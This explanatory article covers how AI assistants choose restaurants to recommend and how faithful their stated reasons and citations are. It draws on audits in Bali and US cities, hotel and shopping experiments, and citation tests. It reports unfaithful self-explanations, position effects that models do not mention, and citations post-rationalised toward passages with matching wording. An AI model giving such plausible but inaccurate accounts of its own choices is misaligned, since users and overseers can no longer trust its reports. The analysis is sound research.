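# How a chatbot explains a restaurant recommendation, and how reliable the explanation is

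## What happens when a chatbot recommends a restaurant and gives its reasons?

A chatbot, or AI assistant, is a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that answers requests in ordinary language. Many people now ask one where to eat, where to stay or what to buy. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) cites industry figures showing that roughly 40 per cent of travellers in the United States used such tools to plan a trip in 2025. The chatbot usually gives brief reasons for its recommendation. When a model explains its own answer in words, researchers call the explanation a self-explanation.

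The city and restaurants in this example are invented, but the exchange takes the usual form. A visitor asks for a Thai dinner near the city centre. The assistant recommends Lotus Table over Saffron Yard and explains that Lotus Table has good local reviews, has coverage in food blogs and the city paper, and cooks northern Thai food. These stated reasons may differ from the factors that affected the recommendation. A factor is anything in the request, the web pages the assistant fetched or the model's training that changes which restaurant the assistant recommends, whether or not the explanation mentions it.

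### How the assistant writes its answer

The chatbot uses a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from Georgetown University's CSET, gives the example of "Mary had a little", which nearly everyone, like a language model, would continue with "lamb". The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for each token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. *How does ChatGPT generate text*, from the University of Central Florida, describes the same cycle, which repeats until the response is complete. The chatbot generates both the name "Lotus Table" and the praise that follows it in this way.

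The chatbot's choice of restaurant often involves chance. A setting called temperature controls how often the chatbot chooses a less probable token. At zero, it always chooses the most probable one. Consumer assistants generally run above zero, so the same request can produce Lotus Table on Monday and Saffron Yard on Tuesday.

The probabilities come from training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of training information: publicly available internet content, information obtained through partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It names the stages of development as data preparation, pre-training and post-training. Pre-training produces the general predictor, and post-training adapts it to answer questions helpfully. A model that answers from training alone can use only what these stages stored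 in its numerical parameters. If bloggers and reviewers wrote often enough about Lotus Table before the training data ended, the name becomes a likely continuation of a request for Thai food in that city. The model doesn't look up web pages when it answers this way, so it has no information about a chef who left last month.

Most assistants can also search for web pages or database entries and add their text to the model's input, which is called retrieval. The model then predicts an answer that continues from both the visitor's request and the fetched text. Training still shapes how the model uses that text, and sometimes whether the text makes any difference. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on language tasks other than restaurant recommendation, in which models still labelled a passage as positive or negative after researchers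 had removed every word that carried the sentiment. So a review's presence in the input does not guarantee that it affected the recommendation. A link beside a sentence does not guarantee this either, because the process that produces citations has errors of its own.

### From a city of restaurants to one name

Baig and colleagues divide a hotel recommendation into three steps: the system retrieves candidates, assembles them into a set, and selects one. A slightly different division is useful for restaurants, because the answer is often a short list. First, a restaurant's name becomes available to the model through a search result or through training. The model then selects a few of the available names for its answer and puts them in order. In the example, Lotus Table and Saffron Yard both reached the final stage, where the model ranked Lotus Table higher.

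In *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) counted 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali and repeatedly put 96 different requests to four assistants with web search switched on: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. Across 2,208 answers, the assistants recommended 689 of the venues and never recommended the other 85.6 per cent. A venue's star rating had no detectable association with whether it appeared in an answer, but among the venues that did appear, those with higher ratings were more likely to be named first.

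Pitenin explains this difference by saying that search determines which venues can appear in the answer, since a venue must be in the pages the system fetches, while the model can use quality cues such as ratings when it writes the answer. That is a sensible explanation, but the study only observed associations and did not experimentally change either the search or the writing stage. It also covers only English requests about two tourist districts, sent through the developers' programming interfaces rather than the consumer apps. Norly, a company that sells AI-visibility tools to hospitality businesses, funded and conducted the study. The analysis plan was public before the main data came in, and some of the results run against the company's commercial interests.

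The same data also show that recommendations vary by chance. Pitenin measured the overlap between two answers to an identical request by dividing the number of venues common to both by the number that appeared in either, so 1 means the same venues and 0 means none in common. The averages ran from 0.22 for Claude, which was limited to two searches per answer, to 0.45 for Gemini. Some of this variation probably arises before the model chooses anything. When Baig and colleagues showed models the same five hotel descriptions five times, with no search involved, the Claude and Gemini models picked the same hotel every time, and only three small open models changed their choice. The tasks and model versions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a chatbot may have recommended Lotus Table partly because the search tool happened to return a page that included it that evening.

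### Where the reasons appear

The chatbot also produces its reasons by predicting text. Once it has written "Lotus Table", it continues with tokens that are likely to follow a recommendation of that restaurant to someone who wants Thai food. People who recommend restaurants in writing mention reviews, press and cooking, so the chatbot is likely to mention them too. These may also be what produced the choice, but the fluency of the explanation is no evidence either way. Herrewijnen and colleagues, following an earlier paper by Sarkar, stress that the same process produces both the answer and the explanation. Whether a model can in any sense observe its own choosing is disputed.

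A chatbot can give its reasons in three places, and the place affects what they could reveal about its choice. Most often it gives them alongside the recommendation. A model writes from left to right, so the wording of a reason that follows the restaurant's name cannot have influenced which name it chose, although the qualities mentioned may have. Baig and colleagues therefore asked for the hotel first and the reason second, to record the choice before any rationalisation, and reversed the order in a smaller set of trials. The reversal changed the measured effect of each hotel feature by at most 0.8 percentage points. Both versions asked for a reason, however, so the comparison does not show whether asking for one changes the choice. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that it may, because asking a model to explain itself has changed how often it answers correctly in other tasks.

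Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is text the model produces before its answer. In a trace for the Thai dinner, the model might list six restaurants, drop two as too far from the centre, and compare the rest. This text becomes part of the input for everything the model writes afterwards, so it can change which restaurant the model recommends. The trace can still be incomplete. Some products display the trace, some display a summary of it, and others keep it hidden.

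The visitor may also ask later why the chatbot chose Lotus Table. The model then runs again on the conversation so far, which includes its recommendation and the new question. Depending on the product, the input may also include the fetched pages or the reasoning trace. Because the conversation already treats Lotus Table as the choice, the model only has to continue it in a way that fits. If the conversation had named Saffron Yard instead, the same process could have produced an equally smooth defence of Saffron Yard.

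### Four claims in one explanation

The assistant's sentence about reviews, press and northern Thai cooking sounds like one statement. It contains or implies four, and each can be true or false separately:

- Lotus Table has these qualities: the reviews are good, the blogs and the city paper did write about it, and the kitchen does cook northern Thai food.
- The assistant consulted these reviews, blogs and articles.
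- These qualities caused the assistant to choose Lotus Table.
- They are good reasons to eat there.

A chatbot that answers from training alone may describe a restaurant correctly without opening a single page. One that searches the web may open a page praising a northern Thai menu that the kitchen dropped a year ago, and repeat the praise. The page may well have caused the recommendation, even though the description is false. False beliefs can explain human actions in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she is unfaithful.

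Readers most easily confuse the claim about causes with the claim about good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between reasons that favour an action, reasons that motivate the person who acts, and reasons that explain the action. In one of its examples, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but a corrupt minister may introduce it because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit. She could still cite child obesity in public, even though it played no part in her decision. In another example, someone has two reasons to vacuum early in the morning, a lack of time later and a wish to annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but acts on only one of them.

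These categories were made for agents who act on reasons, and it is doubtful how much of that applies to a language model. The comparison needs only the weaker distinction between what supports a choice and what produced it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what philosophy and the social sciences offer to designers of explainable software, draws the same distinction. It says that a justification gives grounds for thinking a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it. Northern Thai cooking can be an excellent reason to eat at Lotus Table even if it had no effect on the model's output. This matters little to a visitor who only wants a good dinner, provided the food is as described. Someone who wants to know whether Saffron Yard had a fair chance needs to know what caused the recommendation.

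### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. A faithful explanation of a restaurant recommendation reports the factors that actually produced the choice.

Suppose that Lotus Table and Saffron Yard have equally good reviews and equal press coverage, and that the model picked Lotus Table because its name came first in the search results. "I chose it for its reviews" would then be a plausible but unfaithful explanation, while few diners would accept the faithful one, "I chose it because it was at the top of the list", as a reason to eat there. Baig and colleagues found a mild form of this in their hotel experiment. They shuffled the five hotel descriptions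 at random, so that a hotel's place in the list carried no information about its quality. Averaged over twelve models, a hotel in first place still got the recommendation 3.7 percentage points more often than one in fifth. This is a position effect, a change in the choice caused only by the order of the options. No model mentioned list position in more than 0.7 per cent of its reasons, so position was an unverbalised factor, meaning that it affected the models' choices but they almost never mentioned it in their explanations.

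Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it leads the judge to trust the program for the wrong reasons. The stakes are much lower when choosing a restaurant, but a diner who takes a chatbot's explanation for its real grounds makes the same mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Researchers cannot observe the model's process directly either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, notes that researchers rely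 on indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read simplifies what the model did, so there is nearly always some case where the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. If the model recommended Lotus Table mostly because of its reviews and slightly because of its list position, an explanation that names only the reviews is incomplete but still largely faithful. There is some reason to expect plausibility to improve more than faithfulness, though. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that demand for friendly, convincing interfaces pushes developers to make explanations more plausible, possibly making them less faithful. The paper was warning about incentives and did not measure a decline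 in faithfulness.

### Why Lotus Table and not Saffron Yard

A chatbot can name a real factor in its explanation and still fail to answer the visitor's question. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than some alternative, which they often leave unstated. "Why Lotus Table?" could mean "why there rather than the pizzeria next door?" or "why there rather than Saffron Yard?", and an answer to one may be useless for the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of Elmo drinking water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank the water rather than nothing, but not why he drank it rather than the tea, which would also have quenched his thirst.

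The philosopher Peter Lipton turned this into a rule called the Difference Condition, which *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) sets out. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, one must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. The visitor asked for Thai food, so every serious candidate is Thai. Serving Thai food therefore explains why Lotus Table was eligible, but not why it was recommended over Saffron Yard, which is also Thai. Good reviews don't explain the choice either if both restaurants have them, and the same is true of mentions in food blogs.

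In the hotel experiment, Baig and colleagues described all five hotels in every trial as four-star and close to the city centre, so that neither feature could affect the choice. If a model had given the central location as its reason, that would have been true of the hotel but could not have explained why the model chose it over the other four.

Of the three reasons in the invented exchange, northern cooking is the most likely to explain why the assistant preferred Lotus Table, provided that Saffron Yard cooks in another style. Even then, that difference may not have affected the assistant's choice. A counterfactual test would check this by changing only that detail, so that the pages describe Lotus Table's menu as ordinary Thai food, and seeing whether the assistant then recommends Saffron Yard.

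## Which features of a restaurant get it recommended?

A counterfactual test is easier to imagine for Lotus Table than to run on a real restaurant, because its reviews and press coverage are on dozens of sites that researchers can't edit. Most of the evidence about real restaurants is therefore observational. Researchers send an assistant many requests, record the restaurants it recommends, and look for features that distinguish them from the rest. Such a feature may influence the recommendation, or it may only be correlated with another feature that does.

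Pitenin's audit of Canggu and Ubud, in Bali, is the most useful of these studies for restaurants because it compares the recommended venues with nearly all of their listed competitors.

### How the Bali audit worked

Pitenin built the list of venues from Google's database of businesses, searching Canggu and Ubud patch by patch and splitting any patch that returned the maximum of 20 results. The 96 requests came from eight invented customers, among them a backpacker on a tight budget, a couple on a date and a vegan. Each customer asked about each area in the same six ways. Over seven days, every assistant received every request three to ten times, depending on the assistant.

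The assistants never recommended 85.6 per cent of the venues. Obscure food stalls account for only part of this, because the assistants also left out 72.6 per cent of venues with at least 50 Google ratings. Still, no small group of venues dominated the recommendations. The most recommended, Seniman Coffee in Ubud, received 1.9 per cent of the total, and the top 25 together received 28.5 per cent.

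Pitenin compared the 749 venues that the assistants mentioned with a sample of 620 others. He estimated how strongly each feature was associated with a recommendation while holding the other measured features constant. The estimate for star rating, for example, compares venues with similar numbers of reviews and similar web coverage.

### Being named at all and being named first

The audit gives its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio is the number by which a feature multiplies those odds, so a ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference.

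Suppose a café without a website has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a given answer, which is odds of 1 to 99. The audit's odds ratio for having a website is 1.92, so an otherwise similar café with a website has odds of 1.92 to 99. Its probability of appearing is 1.92 divided by 100.92, or about 1.9 per cent, which is nearly double but still small.

Pitenin ran one analysis of which venues appeared in an answer at all and another of which venue came first among those that appeared:

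| Feature of the venue | Odds ratio for being named at all | Odds ratio for being named first |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own website | 1.92 | 1.33 |
| Number of reviews | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Lists its prices | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| Number of web mentions | 1.44 | 0.92 (not significant) |
| Share of recent reviews | 1.41 (not significant) | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Number of review and blog sites covering it | 0.90 (not significant) | 1.23 |
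| Star rating | 0.89 (not significant) | 1.17 |

"Not significant" means that chance alone could plausibly have produced the difference from 1. Pitenin used a stricter threshold for being named at all, to correct for testing nine features at once. He made no such correction for being named first, but the significant results in that column would all remain significant with it.

The website and price rows compare venues that have the feature with venues that lack it. The other rows show the effect of a difference of one standard deviation, a measure of how far venues typically lie from the average, so ranking the rows by size can mislead. For example, a café two standard deviations above another in its number of reviews has about 2.7 times the odds of appearing, which is a larger increase than a website adds. The audit measured review counts on a logarithmic scale, so going from 50 reviews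 to 500 counts as the same step as going from 500 to 5,000.

### What "good reviews" could mean

An assistant that recommends a restaurant for its "good reviews" could mean that it has many reviews or a high score. In the Bali data, these were associated with success at different stages. Venues with more reviews were more likely to appear, but venues with higher scores were not, once Pitenin accounted for the number of reviews and the other features. The margin of error for star rating runs from 0.76 to 1.03, so even a modest advantage for higher-rated venues is unlikely.

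Suppose Lotus Table averages 4.8 stars from 60 reviews and Saffron Yard averages 4.3 from 2,000. Going by the Bali figures, Saffron Yard is more likely to appear in an answer, other things being equal. If both appear, Lotus Table's higher score improves its chance of being placed first, though Saffron Yard's larger number of reviews still counts in its favour. The assistant could truthfully say that either restaurant has good reviews.

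The advantage from a high score is also fairly small. In an answer that names five evenly matched restaurants, each has a 20 per cent chance of coming first. If the ratio of 1.17 applied, raising one restaurant's rating by a standard deviation would lift its chance to just under 23 per cent. In Pitenin's estimates, the number of reviews and the number of review and blog sites both have higher ratios than rating on the same scale, so the estimates don't support his claim that rating is the strongest signal he measured for the order of venues within an answer.

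There is better evidence that ratings matter once a model has a list of candidates. In the randomised hotel experiment by Baig and colleagues, where every model was given all five hotels, a high guest rating strongly raised a hotel's chance of selection. That fits Pitenin's view that ratings count late in the process. He also advises that a café that raises its rating from 4.3 to 4.7 without gaining more reviews or coverage should not expect assistants to start naming it. This may be right, but the audit compared different cafés and did not follow any café as its rating rose.

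### What "press coverage" could mean

Results for coverage in blogs and newspapers were similarly split. Venues with more mentions across the web were more likely to appear in an answer, but no more likely to come first. Those covered by more review and blog sites were more likely to come first, but no more likely to appear. Pitenin suggests that editorial coverage may affect the order of venues more than whether they appear.

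This contrast is not fully reliable because the two measures overlap. A café that many blogs have covered will usually have many web mentions too. When the analysis holds one measure constant, it captures only the part of the other's influence that the two don't share. Both measures also count praise and criticism equally, so a blogger's complaint about slow service adds as much as a rave review.

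The site the assistants cited most belonged to a venue, Finns Beach Club, and accounted for 5.3 per cent of their 26,993 citations. The Honeycombers, which publishes lists of places to visit, accounted for 3.9 per cent, Tripadvisor for 2.3 per cent, the travel site Wanderlog for 2.2 per cent, and Reddit and YouTube for 1.3 per cent each. An assistant's information about a venue may therefore come from the venue's own marketing. The citations don't show whether a page changed the recommendation, or whether it had more influence because it came from a well-known publication.

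### How far the Bali results can be trusted

All of these ratios are associations, which may not be causal. A professionally run restaurant, for example, is likely to have both a website and other advantages that the audit did not measure. Building a website for a neglected café might therefore improve its chances of being recommended much less than the ratio of 1.92 suggests.

Pitenin openly reports two errors in his own audit that show how easily such results can mislead. At first, venues in the Foursquare database of places seemed to have much better odds of being recommended, with an odds ratio of 1.70. After he corrected mistakes in matching names in the answers to real venues, the ratio fell to 0.84 and was no longer significant. Listing opening hours also seemed to harm a venue's chances. This happened because Pitenin had added 70 venues to the list after the assistants named them,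 and his software had not collected their opening hours.

These results also come only from English requests about one tourist region, sent through programming interfaces. Claude's limit of two searches per answer affected nearly all of its runs, but the main conclusions hold without Claude. Norly, the company behind the audit, sells review-management tools, so it has a commercial interest in finding that reviews and web presence matter, though less of one in finding that star ratings and Foursquare listings don't predict a recommendation.

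Pitenin did not analyse the reasons that the assistants gave, which is the audit's most important limit on the question of explanations. The audit shows which kinds of venue the assistants named, but it can't show whether an assistant that praised a café's reviews had chosen the café because of them.

### Popularity in other studies

*Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) also finds that assistants favour heavily reviewed restaurants. It compares recommended restaurants with a random sample of 216 from municipal inspection lists and with 241 that Google Maps returned for general restaurant searches. The recommended restaurants had far more reviews than the typical restaurant on the inspection lists. The skew was greatest for an open model answering from memory, whose choices had a higher median number of reviews than the Google Maps results. Proprietary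 models chose restaurants with slightly fewer reviews than the Google Maps results. The preference can evidently arise without a web search, perhaps because heavily reviewed restaurants also appear more often in the text that models learn from.

Search may not be the main reason so many restaurants go unmentioned, either. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models about restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of five American cities, on behalf of 320 invented users. In one version of the test, each model had to choose ten venues from a fixed list of 100 real ones in the neighbourhood. On average, a model recommended 41.5 per cent of the venues on its list to none of the users. If the models had picked at random, they would have missed almost none.

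This complicates Pitenin's account, in which search determines which restaurants are candidates and the model mostly arranges the results. In this test every venue was already a candidate, and the models still left out two-fifths of them. They left out fewer venues in neighbourhoods with more Yelp reviews, which again suggests that online attention matters. When Chen and colleagues let the models name any restaurant, adding web search to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did not widen its choices. In three of the five cities, it left out more venues with search than without.

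None of these studies tested the effect of changing a restaurant's popularity. The nearest experiment, *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), concerns shopping. The researchers gave four models requests with about five products to choose from. One product met every requirement, and each of the others missed one. The researchers then added a claim to one of the weaker products, for example that it had sold more than 10,000 units in the past month.

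The models picked the best product less often after this change. Tang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points, although their figures for Gemini 3 Pro imply a drop of 28.5 points, from 84 to 55.5 per cent. An unverified claim about strong sales led models to overlook something the shopper had asked for, though strong sales can be useful information to a shopper. Adding a warning about such cues to GPT-4o's instructions reduced its loss from 19.5 points to 8.5.

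Cues like this seem to have the most influence when the options are closely matched. In a similar test with job applicants, a made-up endorsement of a weaker applicant reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 85 to 73.5 per cent when the best applicant was ahead on one of three criteria. When the best applicant was ahead on two, the endorsement did not reduce accuracy. A city's leading Thai restaurants may also be closely matched, so a line such as "the most popular Thai place in town" could plausibly change which one a chatbot recommends. This is an extrapolation from tests with products and job applicants, on models released in 2024 and 2025.

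### Cuisine and the person asking

Much less evidence supports the remaining reason in the invented exchange, Lotus Table's northern Thai cooking. Pitenin's comparison did not include cuisine. The closest experiment varied the language of the request and counted how many restaurants of each cuisine the models chose.

In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) gave six open models lists of 200 restaurants from Yelp, half Indian and half American, and asked for the best 20. They asked ten questions in each of Southern American English, Indian English, and a mixture of Hindi and English, and repeated every question with 20 different random lists. The models saw only the restaurants' names, so they had to guess each one's cuisine from its name or recall it from training.

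In a list of 20 restaurants, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B chose an average of 5.9 more Indian restaurants when the question mixed Hindi and English than when it was in Southern American English, and 3.78 more when it was in Indian English. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B chose 2.54 and 2.09 more, respectively, and Mistral Small 3.1 chose 3.08 more for Indian English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b showed no significant difference, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b chose fewer Indian restaurants for the Hindi-English questions than for the Southern ones.

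Venkateswaran and colleagues intended the questions to differ only in form, but some also differ in meaning. One of the Southern questions asks for "down-home restaurants", which a model could reasonably interpret as a request for American cooking. Dialect may therefore explain only part of the shift. Dialect would probably have less effect for a visitor who has already asked for Thai food than for one who just wants somewhere good to eat. The researchers analysed only the lists of restaurants, so their results don't show whether a model would mention the user's dialect if asked to explain its choice.

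The user's circumstances also affected price. When Chen and colleagues gave models the same 100 venues for every user, the venues chosen for the highest income group cost more than twice as much per transaction as those chosen for the lowest. Tourists got more expensive suggestions than local residents. Some of this is sensible, since richer people can afford to spend more. But when every user had the same generous budget, the venues chosen for the richest group still cost about $13 more per transaction than those for the poorest.

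Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unintended Bias in Language Model-driven Conversational Recommendation*, found similar effects in a restaurant recommender built on BERT, an older language model that interprets text but doesn't write replies. They changed only the name in requests such as "Can you make a restaurant reservation for Alice?" Requests with names associated with Black people produced 69 per cent of the recommendations in the cheapest price band, and those with names associated with white people produced 31 per cent. Men's names brought more places that serve alcohol, and women's names brought more desserts. The recommender had learned from Yelp reviews and could choose only from a fixed set of venues, so the figures don't apply to a current chatbot.

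### When the restaurant stays the same and the answer changes

A restaurant's rating and press coverage change slowly, but an assistant's recommendations can change from one minute to the next. In Bali, answers to identical requests had an average overlap of only 0.22 to 0.45, depending on the assistant. For lists of five venues, two shared names would give an overlap of 0.25, and three would give 0.43. Rewording a request without changing its meaning reduced the overlap further, from 0.40 to 0.19 for Perplexity and from 0.45 to 0.30 for Gemini. It made almost no difference for Claude, whose answers already varied the most.

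Pitenin repeated 16 of the requests two weeks later, and the answers changed no more than they had between repeats in the original week. The variation therefore seems to come mostly from chance in how the assistants search and write, and little of it from new reviews or articles.

The four assistants' recommendations also differed. Perplexity and OpenAI's model shared about ten of their 20 most frequently recommended venues, while OpenAI's model and Claude shared about 14. Only eight venues were in the top 20 for all four.

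This limits what any stated reason can explain. If an assistant recommends Lotus Table on Monday and Saffron Yard on Tuesday, Lotus Table's reviews can't explain the change, because they are the same on both days. They may still explain why Lotus Table comes up often over hundreds of requests.

Reviews can also stay online after a restaurant closes. The four assistants in Bali recommended permanently closed venues 93 times, naming 14 different places. Invented venues were much rarer. Pitenin found only one name that was probably made up, which appeared ten times among more than 12,000 mentions. Chen and colleagues report a far higher rate in American cities, where 31.1 per cent of the names matched no real local venue when models could name any restaurant. Most of their models had no web search, and the two studies also counted differently. Pitenin left 12.1 per cent of names unmatched, but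 called a name invented only if a further web check supported that.

A café's reviews, blog mentions and website can stay online for years after it closes, and these features were associated with being named by an assistant. An assistant may therefore recommend a closed café for its excellent reviews and describe those reviews accurately.

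## Did the assistant read the reviews and articles it names?

An assistant can say that it recommends Lotus Table "based on local reviews and food blogs" whether or not it looked any up before answering. It may have fetched those pages a few seconds earlier. It may instead have received a star rating from a maps or listings service, without the text of any reviews. Or it may have fetched nothing, in which case any reviews and blog posts behind the recommendation are ones the model learned from in training, perhaps years ago.

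### What assistants fetch when someone asks where to eat

According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search the web automatically when a question would benefit from current information. It typically rewrites the question as one or more search queries and sends them to outside search companies. If someone in San Francisco asks for good restaurants nearby, the query may be "top restaurants San Francisco". If ChatGPT's memory feature has stored that the person is vegan, the query may be "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". After reviewing the first results, ChatGPT may send narrower queries.

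This rewriting affects which blogs the model receives. A search for "top restaurants" will probably return other people's rankings. An explanation that mentions only the food blogs leaves out the query used to find them.

Some of the information doesn't come from ordinary web pages. OpenAI may share a user's location with companies that supply nearby business listings, and ChatGPT can show available tables from OpenTable, Resy or Yelp. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* says the feature also uses content supplied directly by partners, and lists Condé Nast, the Financial Times and Le Monde among its publisher partners.

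Google offers developers a service called Grounding with Google Maps, which supplies Gemini models with data on more than 250 million places. The data include opening hours, menu highlights and "review insights", which let the model describe what customers tend to say. One of Google's sample answers lists an Italian restaurant in Alexandria, Virginia, with 4.2 stars from 411 reviews. A model can write that from the two numbers alone, without the text of any review. Google also sells a lighter version that supplies basic facts about places but no insights from reviews. An assistant can therefore use Google Maps without having any information about what diners wrote.

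Newspapers seem to account for a small share of the links in restaurant answers. Restaurant Business' *How restaurants can show up better in AI search* reports that Yext, a company that sells online-visibility services, counted more than 2.2 million citations in food-service answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Listings on sites such as Yelp and DoorDash made up 41.6 per cent, businesses' own websites 39.8 per cent, and reviews and social media just over 13 per cent. News, internet forums and government sites together made up the remaining 6 per cent or so. The count includes questions about particular branches of chains, so the proportions may differ for someone who just asks where to eat. The figure for reviews may also be too low, since a Yelp listing usually has reviews on the same page.

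When an assistant answers from training alone, "based on local reviews" could still be loosely true if old reviews of Lotus Table made the assistant more likely to name it. But training leaves no list of the pages that had this effect, so nobody can look them up to check.

### What the user can see

The sources listed below an answer may differ from what the model read. ChatGPT's Sources panel shows cited pages together with "other relevant links". According to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, Gemini's links may lead to content related to parts of the response, and some responses have no links.

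Developers who use the programming interface can see more. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation describes a log that distinguishes between running a search, opening a page and looking for text within a page. A food blog could turn up in the search results without the model opening it. *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, from the small independent project Agent Ecosystem Testing, also extracts a list of every web address the system consulted, including those the answer doesn't cite. With both records, a developer could check whether the assistant had opened the city paper's article about Lotus Table.

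### How a link ends up beside a sentence

In many systems, the model writes its own citations. The software labels each fetched passage, for instance with a number, instructs the model to put the right label after each sentence, and then turns the labels into links. The model predicts a label the same way it predicts a word, so after "Lotus Table cooks northern Thai food", it may produce the label of the passage it relied on or that of another passage with similar wording.

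Other systems add the links after writing the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe systems that run a separate search for pages matching the finished sentences. They call these citations unfaithful by design because the citations don't reflect how the model arrived at the answer. According to a 2024 Google help page, Gemini's double-check button highlighted a statement in green if Google Search found similar content, but the accompanying link was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used". Such a link can still help a diner confirm a fact about Lotus Table.

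It is also easy to read too much into links that the model writes itself. OpenAI tells developers that each citation comes with the start and end positions of the text where the source was "used". Those positions show where the citation is in the answer, but not whether the model would have written something else without the page.

### Existence, support and influence

A reader can ask whether a cited page exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether it affected the choice of restaurant. Each question is harder to answer than the one before.

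The easiest check is to open the link and see whether the review or article exists. Wallat and colleagues note that models that don't retrieve sources, especially early versions of ChatGPT, often produced broken links and made up titles and authors. A system that takes its links from real search results has much less opportunity to do this.

To check whether a page supports the assistant's sentence, the reader has to compare the two. The page might be about a different Lotus Table in another city, or its praise might be for the noodles when the assistant cited it as praise for the curries. Even if the page supports the sentence, the information may be out of date.

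Whether a page influenced the recommendation is the hardest thing to tell, because the page looks the same either way. Suppose a listings service returns ten Thai restaurants with Lotus Table at the top, and the model picks it for that reason. It then opens a food blog to find something to say about the restaurant, reads about the northern Thai menu, and describes the menu with a link to the post. The post exists and supports the description, but without it the model would still have recommended Lotus Table and only described it differently.

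This case also shows that a faithful citation can accompany a false explanation of a recommendation. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the page, the page supports the statement it is cited for, and the page had a causal effect on that statement. The blog post meets all three conditions, since the model got the detail about the menu from it. But the post had no effect on the choice of Lotus Table.

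### How often the cited page supports the sentence

Researchers have more often measured whether a cited source supports a chatbot's claim than whether the source influenced the answer. Selvam and Ghosh cite a 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, which found that generative search engines often cited sources that didn't support their claims. Pitenin cites 2026 work by See and colleagues, which found that systems with web search still routinely do this.

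*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) gives figures for a small research agent, a program that searches for sources, reads them and writes a report with citations. The cited source supported 45 per cent of the cited claims when the agent saw less of each source, and 58 per cent when it saw more. When the agent was given sources already known to contain the evidence, support rose from 37 to 58 per cent as it saw more, so the maximum was no higher than with its own search results. Seeing more of each page therefore mattered more than having the correct page. The agent is meant to run on a personal device and is far smaller than the models behind the main consumer assistants, so its error rate is a poor guide to theirs. But any assistant that writes about a restaurant from a two-line search excerpt could plausibly have the same weakness.

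### Citations that follow the wording

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model's citations reflect the pages it used. They gave Command R+, a model that Cohere built to answer from documents, questions with Wikipedia passages. They then copied a short phrase from the model's answer, typically two to four tokens long, into a passage that did not support the answer, and asked the question again to see whether the model would cite that passage.

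Command R+ cited the altered passage 57 per cent of the time when the passage was relevant to the question but not cited in the first answer, 55 per cent when the first answer had cited the passage for something else, and 12 per cent when the passage was random. Wallat and colleagues suspect that the model often answers from memory and then looks for a passage with matching words, which they call post-rationalisation.

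Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one of their examples, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

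The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of the claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9 per cent on a fourth set drawn from the wider web. Three search agents built from the same model, which their developers had trained with rewards for correct answers, did no better overall. Rewarding correct answers doesn't encourage an agent to cite the source it actually used over another.

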